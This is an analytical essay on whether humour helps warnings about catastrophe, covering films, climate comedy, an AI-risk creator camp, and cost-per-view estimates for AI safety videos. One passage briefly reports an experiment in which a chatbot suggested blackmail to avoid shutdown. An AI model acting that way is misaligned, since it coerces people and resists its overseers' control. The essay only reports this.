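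The aggression people hear in satire helps explain why it did worse than puns. But the agency's jokes were mild and still lowered its credibility. The reason may be that they teased the reader, who was the one harming wildlife, whereas the jokes about the atom and the Swiss flag had no victim. This is a guess, because none of these experiments compared a joke about the reader with one about something else while keeping the speaker and subject the same.

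*The impression management benefits of humorous self-disclosures* (Bitterly and Schweitzer, 2019) reports five studies of people revealing something unflattering about themselves. Adding humour made the speaker seem warmer and more competent, but it also made the statements around the joke seem less likely to be true.

This helps a job candidate who has to admit a weakness, because the interviewer likes the candidate more and takes the weakness less seriously. A campaigner, however, wants the warning to be taken seriously. If the effect carries over to warnings, an audience that hears the lawyers joke could think that the speaker is clever and good company, but that the one-in-ten figure wasn't meant literally. Researchers who asked only about the speaker would count this as a success. Keeping the joke well away from the figure might help, since the effect concerned statements close to the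 humour, but no experiment has tested this with a warning about extinction.

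## Comic films and campaigns about nuclear war and climate change

In most of the experiments, people saw a few minutes of comedy at most, and only because a researcher showed it to them. Comic films about catastrophe last longer, usually have better writers, and reach people who chose to watch them. Records of such a film can show who complained, which sponsors left, and how many hours people watched, but not what would have happened if the filmmakers had made a serious film, or none at all.

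If a sponsor leaves a campaign within days of a film and gives the film as its reason, the film almost certainly caused the departure. It is harder to attribute a rise in public worry about nuclear war over several years to a film, because there are many other possible causes. Histories are therefore better evidence of how a joke affected the organisation behind it than of how it affected the audience. They also overrepresent extreme cases, since people remember *Dr. Strangelove* because it is very good and *No Pressure* because it went very badly, and hardly anyone writes about the comic warnings that made no difference.

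### *Dr. Strangelove* and accidental war

Stanley Kubrick's *Dr Strangelove* came out in January 1964. According to the BFI's *Dr Strangelove archive review*, an American general, mentally unbalanced by worries about his health, launches a bomber attack on Russia. The Pentagon orders a recall, but the crews have followed instructions to cut off their radios so that the enemy can't interfere, and only a special code will get through. Much of the comedy depends on a precaution against one danger creating another, so a viewer who gets the joke learns something about how a war could start by accident.

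Nearly everyone Kubrick mocks in *Dr. Strangelove* is powerful, including generals, the president and the president's scientific adviser, and this upset the critics. TCM's *The Critics' Corner on DR. STRANGELOVE* quotes The Washington Post's view that no Communist could dream of a more effective anti-American film, and Bosley Crowther's complaint in The New York Times of "contempt for our whole defense establishment". Crowther found parts of the film brilliant and amusing but called the ending "malefic and sick". According to the Quincy Institute's *On Missing Dr. Strangelove* (2023), he also asked what a picture proved if virtually everybody in it was stupid or insane.

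In these remarks, Crowther was troubled by the film's disrespect for the people in charge of the bombs. He didn't predict that audiences would worry less about nuclear war, although his best-known phrase for the film, a "sick joke", sounds like an accusation of trivialisation. One defender replied that the country was sick, not the film. Someone campaigning against the arms race might have welcomed the disrespect that troubled Crowther.

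A friendlier review, in The New York Review of Books, gives more reason to suspect trivialisation. It called the film Juvenalian satire and described its purpose as "the evacuation of fear and anger" by acting out frightful fantasies. This is close to Freud's relief theory. If the review is right, some people left the cinema calmer than they went in, which would be a poor result for a warning.

The same review mentions *Fail-Safe*, a best-selling novel that treated a similar accident seriously. The philosopher Sidney Hook had written some eighty pages of technical argument to refute its premise. To spare him from doing the same for Kubrick's film, the reviewer said it was frankly a joke and rested "less on verifiable facts than on unconscious terrors". A supporter of the film was therefore recommending message discounting as a defence against critics. This defence probably works, since anyone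 who fact-checks a farce looks foolish. But Hook had at least treated the novel's premise as a claim that might be true. Campaigners who want engineers and officials to argue about how a system could fail may be better off with a serious work that provokes detailed rebuttals.

The Nation's *This Week in 'Nation' History* says that *Dr. Strangelove* prompted a widespread national debate. The surviving reviews show that much of the argument was about taste and patriotism, but they can't establish whether the film changed anyone's mind about accidental war, let alone any policy. The novel *Fail-Safe* was already selling well, so Americans would have discussed accidental war to some extent without Kubrick's film.

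He could also rely on what the New York reviewer called "the universal fear of nuclear accident". People in 1964 knew that the bombs existed and what they did. A film-maker who jokes about AI killing everyone can't assume that the audience already knows about the danger and fears it.

### *No Pressure*

The British campaign 10:10 asked people and organisations to cut their carbon emissions by 10%. On 1 October 2010 it released a four-minute film that its founder, Franny Armstrong, had written with Richard Curtis, the screenwriter of *Four Weddings and a Funeral*. In the film, a cheerful teacher asks her class who will take part. She tells two reluctant children that there is "no pressure", then presses a red button and blows them up, spattering their classmates with blood. The same thing happens to some office workers, a football coach and the actress Gillian Anderson, who thought recording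 the film's voice-over was enough of a contribution. A spokesman told edie, an environmental news site, that the campaign wanted to get climate change back into the headlines "whilst making people laugh".

10:10 took the film off its website the same day. Milmo (2010) reports in *Climate change film blows up in Richard Curtis's face* that the campaign also scrapped plans to show the film in cinemas, after members of the public and important backers, including the charity ActionAid, said they were "appalled". The campaign's first apology said that many people had found the film extremely funny "but unfortunately some didn't", and ended, "Oh well, we live and learn." A few days later the campaign's director, Eugenie Harvey, apologised more fully to the sponsors, delivery partners and board members whom the film had embarrassed.

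By then 10:10's partners were leaving. Sony condemned the film and cut its ties with the campaign. Kyocera and Eaga disappeared from the list of sponsors, although the phone company O2 refused to dissociate itself. The climate group 350.org pulled out of a joint day of action due nine days after the release, citing its commitment to nonviolence "in word and deed". Because Sony and 350.org gave the film as their reason, these losses are the best-established effects of a joke among the cases here.

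It is less clear whom the film was meant to mock. The Guardian, which had exclusive rights to show it first, later described it as a spoof of "hectoring greens". On that reading, the campaigners were laughing at themselves, and the script is quite a sharp sketch of reactance, in which an activist promises people a free choice and then punishes them for choosing wrongly. But the people who die are the unconvinced, and Armstrong obscured any self-mockery before the release by saying that clearly nobody should really be blown up, but "maybe a little amputating would be a good place to start".

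Benign violation theory explains the film-makers' misjudgement fairly well. The violence seemed benign to them because they knew they were harmless. Viewers who already suspected environmentalists of wanting to run their lives could not be sure of that. Kant and Norman's point about tellers and listeners applies here almost exactly.

Opponents kept the film in circulation. The columnist Dominic Lawson observed that whenever 10:10 tried to pull it from YouTube, its critics posted it again. In the United States, Fox News' *School children blown up for not fighting climate change in controversial ad* described the anger of critics and the "sheepish embarrassment" of supporters, while The American Spectator's *Not Intended for the Unsophisticated U.S. Audience* reprinted the first apology to mock it. Bill McKibben, a founder of 350.org, called the film "the kind of stupidity that hurts our side".

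The film got 10:10 the attention it wanted. Campaigners normally have to pay or beg people to share a video, but much of this film's extra audience came through opponents who shared it for free, as evidence against the campaign. Nobody can tell from the headlines whether ordinary viewers became less worried about the climate, and some may simply have laughed.

A film about extinction could avoid part of this problem, because death doesn't look like a punishment for disagreeing if everyone dies, including the campaigner. It would look like a punishment if the machine killed only the sceptics, or if they died first and the film dwelt on their deaths.

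### *Don't Look Up*

In Adam McKay's *Don't Look Up*, which reached Netflix on 24 December 2021, two astronomers discover that a comet will destroy the Earth and can't get anyone to care. The president promises to deflect it, then learns that it contains valuable minerals and starts denying the danger, with "Don't Look Up" as her slogan. McKay meant the comet to stand for climate change, but a comet like this would kill everybody at once, so the plot is closer to a warning about extinction than most climate comedy is.

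People watched *Don't Look Up* for more than 152 million hours in one week, a record for a Netflix film, according to The Press and Journal's *Don't Look Up makes Netflix history with record-breaking amount of views*. No Film School's *'Don't Look Up' Soars to Become Netflix's Second-Largest Film of All Time* later put the total at 321.5 million hours, with the film in the top ten in 94 countries. The film runs for 2 hours and 18 minutes, so that total equals about 140 million complete viewings, though many people will have stopped early and others will have shared a screen.

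An article in The Conversation, *Don't Look Up shows bashing people over the head with facts*, argues that this popularity matters in itself, because people treat a subject as more important when the media cover it more. It also attributes part of the film's popularity to its famous cast. Leonardo DiCaprio and Jennifer Lawrence might have drawn a large audience to a serious film about a comet, so the viewing figures don't measure how much the jokes attracted viewers.

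Critics liked *Don't Look Up* less than the public did. On Rotten Tomatoes, 56% of 305 reviews are positive, while the audience score is 78%. Several complaints were about the film's value as a warning. The Royal Scottish Geographical Society's article, *The quest to engage people on climate change*, suggests that the film's obvious comparisons with real life could alienate the people it was trying to persuade, and that it probably attracted viewers who already agreed. A reviewer at Skeptical Science expected it to leave some people more pessimistic about the prospects for action. Climate Outreach, a British charity, thought it would alarm many people but not move all of them to act.

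The European Center for Populism Studies compares the film unfavourably with *Dr. Strangelove*, which it finds far more terrifying, partly because Kubrick put the jokes so close to serious discussion of military policy. This criticism is more useful than the usual one that a film was too silly. It implies that a comic warning needs enough real argument around the jokes to keep the danger believable.

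The climate scientist Michael Mann defended the film. He told The World's *Climate fiction just got a huge boost of star power* (2022) that talking about climate change directly makes people defensive, because denial has become ideological for some of them. He described the front door as "bolted shut" and humour and satire as a side door. If he is right that humour can reach people who resist the subject, the film should have done some good among American conservatives.

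Marshall and Lu's *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?*, a newsletter from the climate marketing group Potential Energy, reports on a survey with more than 2,700 responses from across the United States. Democrats who watched the film *Don't Look Up* became 1% more supportive of immediate government action on the climate and independents 9% more, but Republicans became 15% less supportive.

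The film's overall effect would then depend on who watched it. Suppose that half of the audience were Democrats, 30% were independents and 20% were Republicans. The average change would be

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 9 + 0.2 \times (-15) = +0.2$$

per cent, or practically nothing. With equal numbers of each, support would fall by 1.7%. The preaching to the converted that critics complained about would, on these figures, have limited the damage.

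The figures need caution, however, because people were not assigned to watch the film. If the survey compared viewers with non-viewers, the Republicans who watched may already have differed from those who didn't. If it asked viewers how the film had changed them, Republicans who hated it may have answered out of irritation. Still, humour also seemed to divide the parties in the Kimmel experiment.

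Merry and Payne reached a more hopeful result. In *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up*, they used a survey of 2,045 Americans to study concern about climate change, motivation to act and support for policies. Among both Republicans and Democrats, viewers who had been deeply immersed in the story held stronger pro-environmental attitudes.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the other survey. Merry and Payne compared more absorbed viewers with less absorbed ones, so a minority of Republicans could have been gripped by the film and concerned about the climate while most Republican viewers were annoyed by it. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because people who already worry about the climate will find it easier to become absorbed in a story about scientists whom nobody believes. The survey ran from 18 April to 10 May 2022 (Buckley, Clayton and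 colleagues, 2023, *Faculty Research Report on American Public Opinion*). It used quotas to match the population and excluded anyone who failed any of four attention checks, which makes the sample more trustworthy. But a survey four months after the release can't show what viewers thought before they saw the film.

Even if immersion were proven to have an effect, that would support good stories more than jokes, because a gripping serious film might work just as well.

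### Students and willing audiences

Beth Osnes and Max Boykoff, who help to run Inside the Greenhouse at the University of Colorado, think satire is often the wrong kind of comedy for climate change. They warn in CU Boulder's *Students and pros make climate change joke seriously* (2022) that it can put people off. In *Good-natured comedy to enrich climate communication*, Osnes, Boykoff and Chandler (2019) argue that satire by definition has a target, often with an element of cruelty, and so may divide people further. They prefer comedy that is kind in intent. In one of their sketches, a family takes its grandmother, who is a refrigerator, on a last holiday before recycling her. She is hard of hearing and keeps ruining the family photograph, and the audience learns that a carelessly dumped refrigerator can leak a potent greenhouse gas.

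The project has tried to measure its effects on both performers and audiences. The encouraging student figures in the climate experiments section come from a survey completed by 30 of the 40 students in a 2018 class. It asked whether "the experience of joy and/or fun" increased their ability to sustain their commitment to climate action, and 25 said yes. One student who said no wrote that a person is either dedicated to the subject or not, "fun or not". The question was about fun in general and is hard to answer no to. If the ten students who declined or didn't finish the survey had all said no, the figure would have fallen from 83% to 63%.

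The class wrote its games and sketches for families visiting Rocky Mountain National Park, assuming that people who travel to a park value nature and would be receptive. Osnes and colleagues report that the audiences laughed and that even families with small children stayed to the end. But to avoid endangering the park's funding, the performers called the show "Good Natured Fun" and did not directly mention climate change or global warming. Audiences may have enjoyed the show partly because it did not warn them about anything.

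Evidence from adult audiences is thin. Boykoff and Osnes (2019), in *A Laughing Matter*, studied two student-led comedy events. Hood (2018), in *Comedy could boost public engagement in climate change*, reports that audiences were more open to solving problems and engaging with climate change afterwards. But people who go to a student show about the climate are likely to know a performer or care about the subject already. The project's first comedy night drew about 75 people on a snowy St Patrick's Day (Inside the Greenhouse, *An Experimental Evening of 'Comedy for Climate Change'*), and people willing to go out that night were probably not hard to reach. Without a similar audience at a serious event for comparison, it is also impossible to tell whether the comedy or the evening spent on the subject made the difference.

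Professional shows have the same problem. The Center for Media & Social Impact, a research centre in Washington, surveyed about 120 people at a climate comedy show and found that 49% were heavy consumers of comedy and 60% were aged 18 to 24. Judging by responses to the mock weather forecasts, that age group is the most likely to respond well.

In *Using humor to talk about climate change*, Boykoff responds to the criticism that humour trivialises the problem by saying that the greater risk is that people stop talking about it at all. That may be true of a subject people are tired of hearing about, and it is a good reason to joke for students who face years of grim reading. It is a weaker argument for joking about a new danger that people have barely begun to discuss.

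### Who the joke is on

*Dr. Strangelove* mocked the powerful and angered people who identified with them. The campaign behind *No Pressure* lost its allies because the film appeared to mock people who disagreed. *Don't Look Up* ridiculed a president, the media and a technology mogul, but also the ordinary people who believed them. Viewers who had voted for a similar politician could reasonably feel mocked too, which may be why Republicans reacted badly.

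Joking about the powerful therefore looks like the safest choice for a satirist, which fits Burgers and Brugman's result on social actors. But the comparison is confounded because Kubrick didn't need the Pentagon's goodwill after 1964, whereas 10:10 depended on sponsors and schools. An AI safety group that hopes to advise the companies it criticises is more like 10:10, and could lose access by mocking them even if the public agreed with every joke.

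Comedy that mocks no one avoids these drawbacks, but it is better suited to problems that families can act on themselves, for example by recycling a refrigerator. Households can do little about a company that is building a dangerous machine, and a sketch that avoids blaming anyone will struggle to explain who has to change.

Comedians can also put themselves and the audience on the same side. In a video described in The Conversation, the British comedian Jo Brand translates climate scientist Mark Maslin's account of fossil fuel subsidies as "paying a bunch of rich dudes" to ruin the future, then asks, "Who's the stupid species now?" The joke is hardest on the rich, but it includes Brand and her audience. Maslin can leave most of the joking to her. The video has had over 3 million views, but that figure doesn't measure how it affected anyone's trust in Maslin.

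In 2018, Sarah Silverman similarly sided with her audience against billionaires, complaining that the ones who caused climate change would be fine while everyone else cooked. That joke doesn't work for human extinction because the billionaires would die too, though a comedian could still mock them for not realising it.

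## Advocates who use comedy to spread warnings about AI

The founders of Plz Don't Kill Us gathered people who might be funny and had them make videos, whereas Kubrick and McKay each warned of catastrophe with a single comic film. In July 2026 nearly 60 video creators, many of them beginners, lived rent-free for the month at Lighthaven, a converted hotel in Berkeley, California. Each had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day, and anyone who missed the 11:59 pm deadline had to leave. According to Transformer, some of the money came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the best-established organisations warning that AI could cause human extinction.

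Aella, a blogger, amateur data scientist and sex worker, and Ronny Fernandez, who blogs as ratorthodox, founded Plz Don't Kill Us. Its website had rainbow Comic Sans lettering over floating sparkles, while the Frame Fellowship, a more conventional programme for creators in the same area, used plain white type on black. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Frame's fellows had to devote 60% of their output over eight weeks to AI's effects on society. Plz Don't Kill Us had no quota and allowed videos about anything, as long as they weren't carelessly wrong or needlessly cruel. One organiser, a MIRI employee who goes by keltan, said fellows kept assuming they had to make videos about AI safety, and the organisers kept telling them to "do silly things".

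The silliness was partly meant to overcome distrust. CJ the X, a video essayist who has advised MIRI on communications and was a mentor at the camp, once told people at a MIRI retreat that everyone hated them. CJ later heard that the camp had come out of that rant, which Fernandez called "about 40% true". Wyn, one of the fellows, said that people don't believe Mark Zuckerberg because "he talks like a robot", and that many AI safety people talk the same way.

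In the experiments with scientists and government agencies, jokes mostly lowered trust or had no effect on it. But if people expect AI campaigners to sound like software executives, expectancy violations theory gives some reason to think a goofy one would pleasantly surprise them. A goofy stranger has no expertise to support the warning, though, so viewers who hear from a comic creator that machines may kill everyone still have to decide whether that person would know.

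The application form was deliberately crude. After ordinary questions about AI and making videos, it asked applicants whether they would rather have sex with a dead cow or a live one, and why. keltan told Transformer that the question let people rule themselves out if the other campers were likely to shock them. Fernandez said it showed that the camp had no public relations department. He also said that some people worried about extinction had begged the founders to remove it. In the ratorthodox essay, he adds that details like this, along with his and Aella's public talk of sex and drugs, guarantee that the camp will never take money from the AI company Anthropic, and so signal that it isn't for sale.

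The question got the camp noticed. Gazetteer SF's *Aella wants to know how you’d defile a cow* reports that online commenters kept returning to it after the singer Grimes promoted the camp on TikTok. Some asked what the catch was in a free month with a $2,000 stipend, and others called the camp a cult or a sex trafficking scheme. The writer thought some commenters were trolls who disliked a woman writing openly about sex. Still, much of this early attention went to the joke and the people behind it rather than to AI. The question may also have put off people AI campaigners don't currently reach, since anyone who disliked the founders' humour had an obvious reason not to apply.

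The organisers wanted people who could explain AI better than the people Aella called "nerds". They hoped that some fellows would build audiences who trusted them and then raise the subject unprompted. They also wanted to know famous people they could call on in an emergency.

These aims conflict. Tyler Alterman, who used to work full-time in effective altruism, imagined what would happen if someone like Ariana Grande started warning her 363 million Instagram followers about AI. Alterman thought this would be jarring and alienate many of them. Popular creators are useful to campaigners largely because their audiences don't see them as campaigners, and each warning weakens that advantage.

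### What went viral

The camp's most successful AI video came from Avisha NessAiver, who was already an experienced science communicator when he arrived. His TikTok correcting misinformation about how much water data centres use got more than 6 million views and 800,000 likes, and he followed it with another that added nuance. Transformer points out that an influential essay by Andy Masley, which made the same correction at great length, got 452 likes. The comparison overstates the video's advantage, because people can like a TikTok with one tap after watching for ten seconds. Even so, it is good evidence that an entertaining person can take a technical point to an audience that an essayist won't reach.

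But NessAiver's point was that one complaint about AI is exaggerated. Some viewers may have come away less worried about AI in general. Others may be more willing to believe him about a worse danger later, having seen that he doesn't repeat every charge against the industry, though nobody measured either effect.

Most fellows never went viral, and some of the other fellows' hits had nothing to do with AI. In the most viewed video on the camp's own feed, a young woman runs towards a friend who will hug her no matter what she has done, unless she has texted her ex-boyfriend. In another popular video, a fellow tries to make salt from his tears.

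Avalon Warren is closer to the organisers' idea of success. She arrived with over 1.3 million followers on Instagram and TikTok, mostly for videos about hair, make-up and fashion. By the end of the camp she had also posted about a security breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Her followers had not gone looking for news about AI. People like them were missing from the climate experiment, in which every video on offer was about the climate, and a trusted creator may reach them without a joke.

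The organisers had not fully reviewed the camp when it ended, though they had put up a button to apply for the next one. They hadn't surveyed viewers before and after, and they had no comparison group of similar creators who didn't attend, so the view counts can't show what the camp added. keltan thought its main contribution was finding talented people and getting them to work on the problem. The organisers could check this claim about recruitment fairly easily by counting how many fellows are still making videos about AI a year later.

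### Winning attention without doing the persuading

Fernandez had doubts about the project, and in the ratorthodox essay he calls himself a promoter of moral panic. He means that people who spread alarm have a bad record, not that the danger is imaginary. He notes that the people behind the panic over Dungeons & Dragons in the early 1980s were also sure they were right, so he thinks he should follow rules he would want them to have followed.

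People are more likely to watch an attractive person make an argument, and also more likely to believe it. Fernandez thinks the first effect is mostly fine, because attention is scarce and people have to choose what to watch somehow. He calls the second "irredeemably dumb" and thinks campaigners should avoid exploiting it. He suggests that the same distinction applies to many other features of presentation. It seems to apply to humour too. A joke may fairly persuade someone to press play, but it shouldn't make the argument seem stronger.

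Campaigners would find this rule hard to follow, because a joke that attracts people goes on affecting what they think. In advertising research, people's amusement seemed to carry over directly to their opinion of the brand, and the wildlife agency's jokes changed how expert it seemed. Titles have the same problem. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk called Species, told an audience of creators about a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the video flopped until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", using a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views. The new title attracted viewers, but it also gave them an idea of how frightened to be before they had heard any evidence.

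Fernandez accepts that there is a trade-off between reach and quality of reasoning. He imagines rating each possible video on how much it adds to the political will to do something about AI companies and on how well its viewers think afterwards. Among the best available videos, a gain on one measure means a loss on the other. He expects people to disagree about where to aim, but he thinks nobody should aim for either extreme, whether a dull, scrupulous essay that nobody reads or a thrilling clip that leaves a million people more confused.

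He also gives a strong argument against his own camp. Sceptics don't have time to look for the best case for every cause, so they judge a cause by the average argument they come across. Thousands of weak videos could lower that average and make the cause look foolish, even if every careful essay is still available.

Fernandez calls this objection "galaxy-brained", meaning overly clever. His simple argument is that private companies are gambling with everyone's lives and that people ought to know. He thinks a complicated objection has to be exceptionally strong to defeat a simple argument, and that this one is not strong enough.

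The objection isn't very complicated, though. Anyone who has formed an opinion of cyclists from the worst one they met that morning has reasoned in much the same way. A better reply would ask who sees the weak arguments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone has read two careful essays that each deserve 8 out of 10 for reasoning, and then sees eight clips that each deserve 3. The average falls from 8 to

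$$\frac{2 \times 8 + 8 \times 3}{10} = 4$$

Someone who would never have read the essays goes from no argument to an average of 3, which may well be an improvement. The damage is therefore mainly among people who already follow the debate, such as journalists and legislators' advisers. Few of them probably follow Avalon Warren, but a clip that spreads widely enough will reach them too.

Fernandez nearly withdrew in April 2026 after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, days before the launch. The suspect appeared to hold views close to those Fernandez wanted to spread. Fernandez set aside eight hours to reconsider and decided that a first camp was worth trying. He would not tolerate incitement to violence and would disown creators who kept misleading people through negligence.

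The second rule is hard to apply to comedy. If a campaigner says in a lecture that AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, Fernandez can ask where the figure comes from. In the lawyers joke the same figure is the set-up, and a comedian could reply that it wasn't meant literally. Fernandez expects his hardest cases to be creators who seem to make their viewers stupider, though he can't say exactly how, and comedy will probably produce many of these.

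### Distrust, mockery and money

The reporter for Transformer thinks the camp's main weakness is political. Its founders are libertarians who rarely want governments to restrict anything except AI development, so they have no villain to offer. CJ the X suspects that without a moral argument the camp will reach only people who already agree with its founders. The reporter suggests that this argument might be that billionaires are evil, for a left-wing audience, or that AI weakens the family, for a right-wing one.

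This conflicts with *Don't Look Up*, whose recognisable villain may have put Republicans off. CJ could answer that a joke with no target doesn't put anyone off because nobody cares about it. Both points may be right, in which case campaigners have to choose between mildly amusing a wide audience and moving a partisan one.

The camp's organisers said they wanted fellows to think for themselves, and Fernandez said he would encourage anyone who wanted to make videos arguing against taking extinction seriously. The Transformer reporter watched hundreds of the camp's videos and saw none that did this. Everybody at the camp may have found the case convincing, but fellows were also living there for free with people they admired, and nearly all of those the reporter spoke to had applied because of Aella. Fernandez worried that they would have an incentive to agree.

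Some of the fellows took their posters to the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco that July. One read "EVEN THE CEOs WILL DIE", a joke that anybody can follow and a reminder that extinction would kill billionaires too. Another was a demand for the return of "OUR GLORIOUS TRANSHUMANIST FUTURE". People who know that transhumanists hope to improve humans with technology may find that charming, but a passer-by could reasonably conclude that the protesters were as odd as the companies.

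Becca, an opera singer at the camp, went to the protest and cringed. She said her friends, who have no interest in AI, already feel an "automatic ick" when the subject comes up, and that the protest "makes us very dunkable", meaning easy to mock. This is one person's reaction, but she had just spent weeks with the campaigners and wanted to like them, so strangers may have felt worse. Playfulness doesn't protect a group from ridicule if outsiders can't tell which parts are meant as jokes.

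The most hostile criticism came from Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, who called the movement's inner circle "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". Dark money is political spending by donors who stay hidden. A16z had finished running its own eight-week camp for content creators a couple of weeks earlier, so the complaint looks selective, but that doesn't answer it. The charge is weak against the funding of Plz Don't Kill Us, because MIRI's part in it is public. It is stronger when applied to what viewers see, because someone watching a sketch about a bad ex-boyfriend can't tell that an institute concerned with AI risk helped to pay for the month in which the creator made it.

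When the reporter asked about manufacturing a movement that looks spontaneous, most fellows and organisers shrugged. One said the camp did "fit the technical definition". Wyn argued that artists have always needed somebody's money and that funding doesn't determine whether audiences connect with them. That is a fair defence of the ex-boyfriend sketch, but it works less well if the same creator later tells a trusting audience that AI might kill them, because viewers who then learn about the funding may feel deceived about the jokes as well.

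Hiring an established entertainer avoids the secrecy, but the entertainer may not believe the warning. ControlAI openly sponsored an episode of SciShow, a science programme made by the YouTube star Hank Green, and it got 1.8 million views. Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he takes the various views of AI seriously, but leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". His audience may trust him more for saying so, but the presenter's belief in the warning is what would count most with viewers who can't judge the argument for themselves.

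### *Last Laugh*

Plz Don't Kill Us mixed comedy with whatever else its fellows chose to post, while the AI Risk Network's *Last Laugh* (2025) is a comedy show about the end of the world. John Sherman hosts it with three stand-up comedians, who change from episode to episode, and its slogan is "Let's laugh while we still can." In the hour-long second episode, released on 13 August 2025, Dan St. Germain, Elizabeth Booker Houston and Jason Weems discuss whether AI will make sex boring. The episode notes advertise jokes along with "real talk about extinction risk" and include a request to send the episode to a friend who thinks AI peaked with Clippy, the cartoon paperclip that used to offer help in Microsoft Office.

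The show's design makes sense given the experiments on trust, because the comedians do the joking and Sherman doesn't have to risk looking flippant. The notes link to a page for contacting elected representatives, which gives worried listeners something to do. But an hour is a long time for someone who isn't interested in AI, and listeners can tell the subject from the names *Last Laugh* and AI Risk Network before they start. The most likely newcomers are probably stand-up fans who follow one of the guests.

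The show's podcast listing has no audience figures. The closest substitute is a ranking of AI safety channels by viewing relative to spending, which includes the network as a whole.

### What a dollar of attention buys

In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to work out which makers of AI safety videos use money best. Their post, *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”* (2025), takes its name from GiveWell, an organisation that compares charities by how much good they do per dollar. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

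$$V \times L \times W \times Q_a \times Q_f \times Q_m$$

Here $V$ is the number of views, $L$ the length of the video in minutes and $W$ the share of it that people watch. The other three terms are judgements:

- $Q_a$ is the importance of the audience. An average person anywhere in the world counts as 1, and an audience consisting only of the president of the United States might count as a billion.
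- $Q_f$ is how well the message gets across, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, the best-known YouTuber on AI safety.
- $Q_m$ is how far the message matches what the person doing the sum wants people to hear, from −1 for the exact opposite to 1.

Miles's own channel makes the simplest example. Its viewers would have needed about 96 million minutes to watch everything they clicked on, and Abramovitch assumed that they watched a third of it, or 31.6 million minutes. He rated the audience at 12, because several people had told him that they worked in AI safety thanks to Miles, and the other two terms were 1. He put the cost at $100,000 a year for ten years. The result is

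$$\frac{31{,}600{,}000 \times 12 \times 1 \times 1}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 379$$

adjusted minutes per dollar. Then Miles replied. He had received only about $300,000 in total, and Abramovitch had left out his popular appearances on another channel, Computerphile. The table shows what the corrections do to the estimate, leaving out the earliest Computerphile videos.

| Data | Minutes watched | Cost | Adjusted minutes per dollar |
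|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 31.6 million | $1,000,000 | 379 |
| With Computerphile | 121.2 million | $1,000,000 | 1,455 |
| With Computerphile, counting only grants | 121.2 million | $300,000 | 4,849 |

Chen defended the higher cost, saying it was meant to include the value of unpaid work. But the method's result for the field's most famous channel can change nearly thirteenfold in a comment thread, so we can't yet learn much from it about smaller channels.

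Abramovitch estimated that good channels get 150 to 300 adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar. A dollar spent promoting a YouTube video buys about eight minutes, and a dollar spent on a Super Bowl advertisement buys about the same, or 24 after adjusting for its mostly American audience. Paying people the average global wage to watch would buy ten minutes per dollar.

keltan's stated hope for Plz Don't Kill Us was to get more views per dollar than advertising would. Abramovitch's price for promoting a video is three cents for a view of about 15 seconds, which happens to be the camp's minimum length. If nearly 60 fellows received the $2,000 stipend, the stipends alone came to almost $120,000, enough to buy about 4 million views. NessAiver's video beat that by itself. CJ described the camp as a "multi-million-dollar thing", however, and $2 million would buy about 67 million views. Nor is it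 obvious that an advertiser with a warning to spread should count views of a video about texting an ex-boyfriend.

The ranking contains no purely comic channel. When the commenter Michael Dickens reordered the ten channels by views per dollar, the AI Risk Network came sixth with 8 views per dollar, while AI in Context came second with 36. The network was also sixth in two rankings that accounted for minutes watched. Because it makes interviews and documentaries as well as comedy, we can infer very little about *Last Laugh* from its position.

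Michael Trazzi's TikTok account came first in Dickens's list, with 217 views per dollar. Trazzi posts short clips about AI, mostly from other people's interviews, in a format similar to the camp's but with a different tone. Abramovitch gave the clips an overall quality of 0.1, but Trazzi had a higher opinion of TikTok viewers and thought 1 was fairer. By Trazzi's count, the clips got about 160 minutes of viewing per dollar. Abramovitch's rating reduces that to 16 adjusted minutes, which is worse value than the Super Bowl, while Trazzi's leaves it at 160, which is nearly seven times better.

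Spartz wrote in the comments that advertisers pay roughly 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short video than for a view of a long one, because creators of short videos have little influence over what their followers do. At that rate, NessAiver's 6 million views would be worth between 60,000 and 600,000 views of a longer video. Selling a product isn't the same as spreading a warning, but advertisers do find out whether people bought what they advertised.

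### Watching is not changing one's mind

Several commenters objected that the unit counts time, when campaigners want people to learn, change their minds and act. One suggested that 100 million people watching a two-minute introduction would be better than 4 million watching for an hour, but the formula scores the second audience higher, at 240 million minutes against 200 million. Abramovitch was unsure about that choice, but thought that an hour with 5 or 6 million people would be better than two minutes with 100 million, because nobody takes action after a very short video. If most of the benefit comes from the first minute, the formula undervalues comic clips that introduce the subject, but if Abramovitch is right, it values them about correctly.

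A more serious problem for comedy is that the formula can't represent trivialisation. $Q_m$ is negative only when the message is wrong, and Abramovitch expected $Q_f$ to lie between 0.01 and 10 for relevant videos. A funny video with the right message would therefore get a positive score even if it left viewers less worried than before, and a bigger audience would raise that score. Anyone using these scores to choose between a comic video and a serious one would miss this effect, which is the worst the joke could have.

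People still used the numbers to raise enthusiasm. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* invited applications for a three-month programme under the heading "An opportunity for attention arbitrage", citing about 120 minutes of viewing per dollar.

Viewers' actions can be counted, though less easily than minutes watched. In May 2025 the YouTube channel Siliconversations released "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", a title that is a near-parody of spam advertising, and asked viewers to email their representatives through a tool made by ControlAI. Trazzi reports about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or 2.5%. ControlAI's collaboration with a much larger channel, Rational Animations, got 1.4 million views but fewer emails, so its rate must have been below about 0.15%.

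The jokey title may have helped attract viewers, but Trazzi attributes the emails to the video's relentless requests for them. A dull video with as many requests might have worked as well, and regular viewers of a small channel may be unusually willing to act on them.

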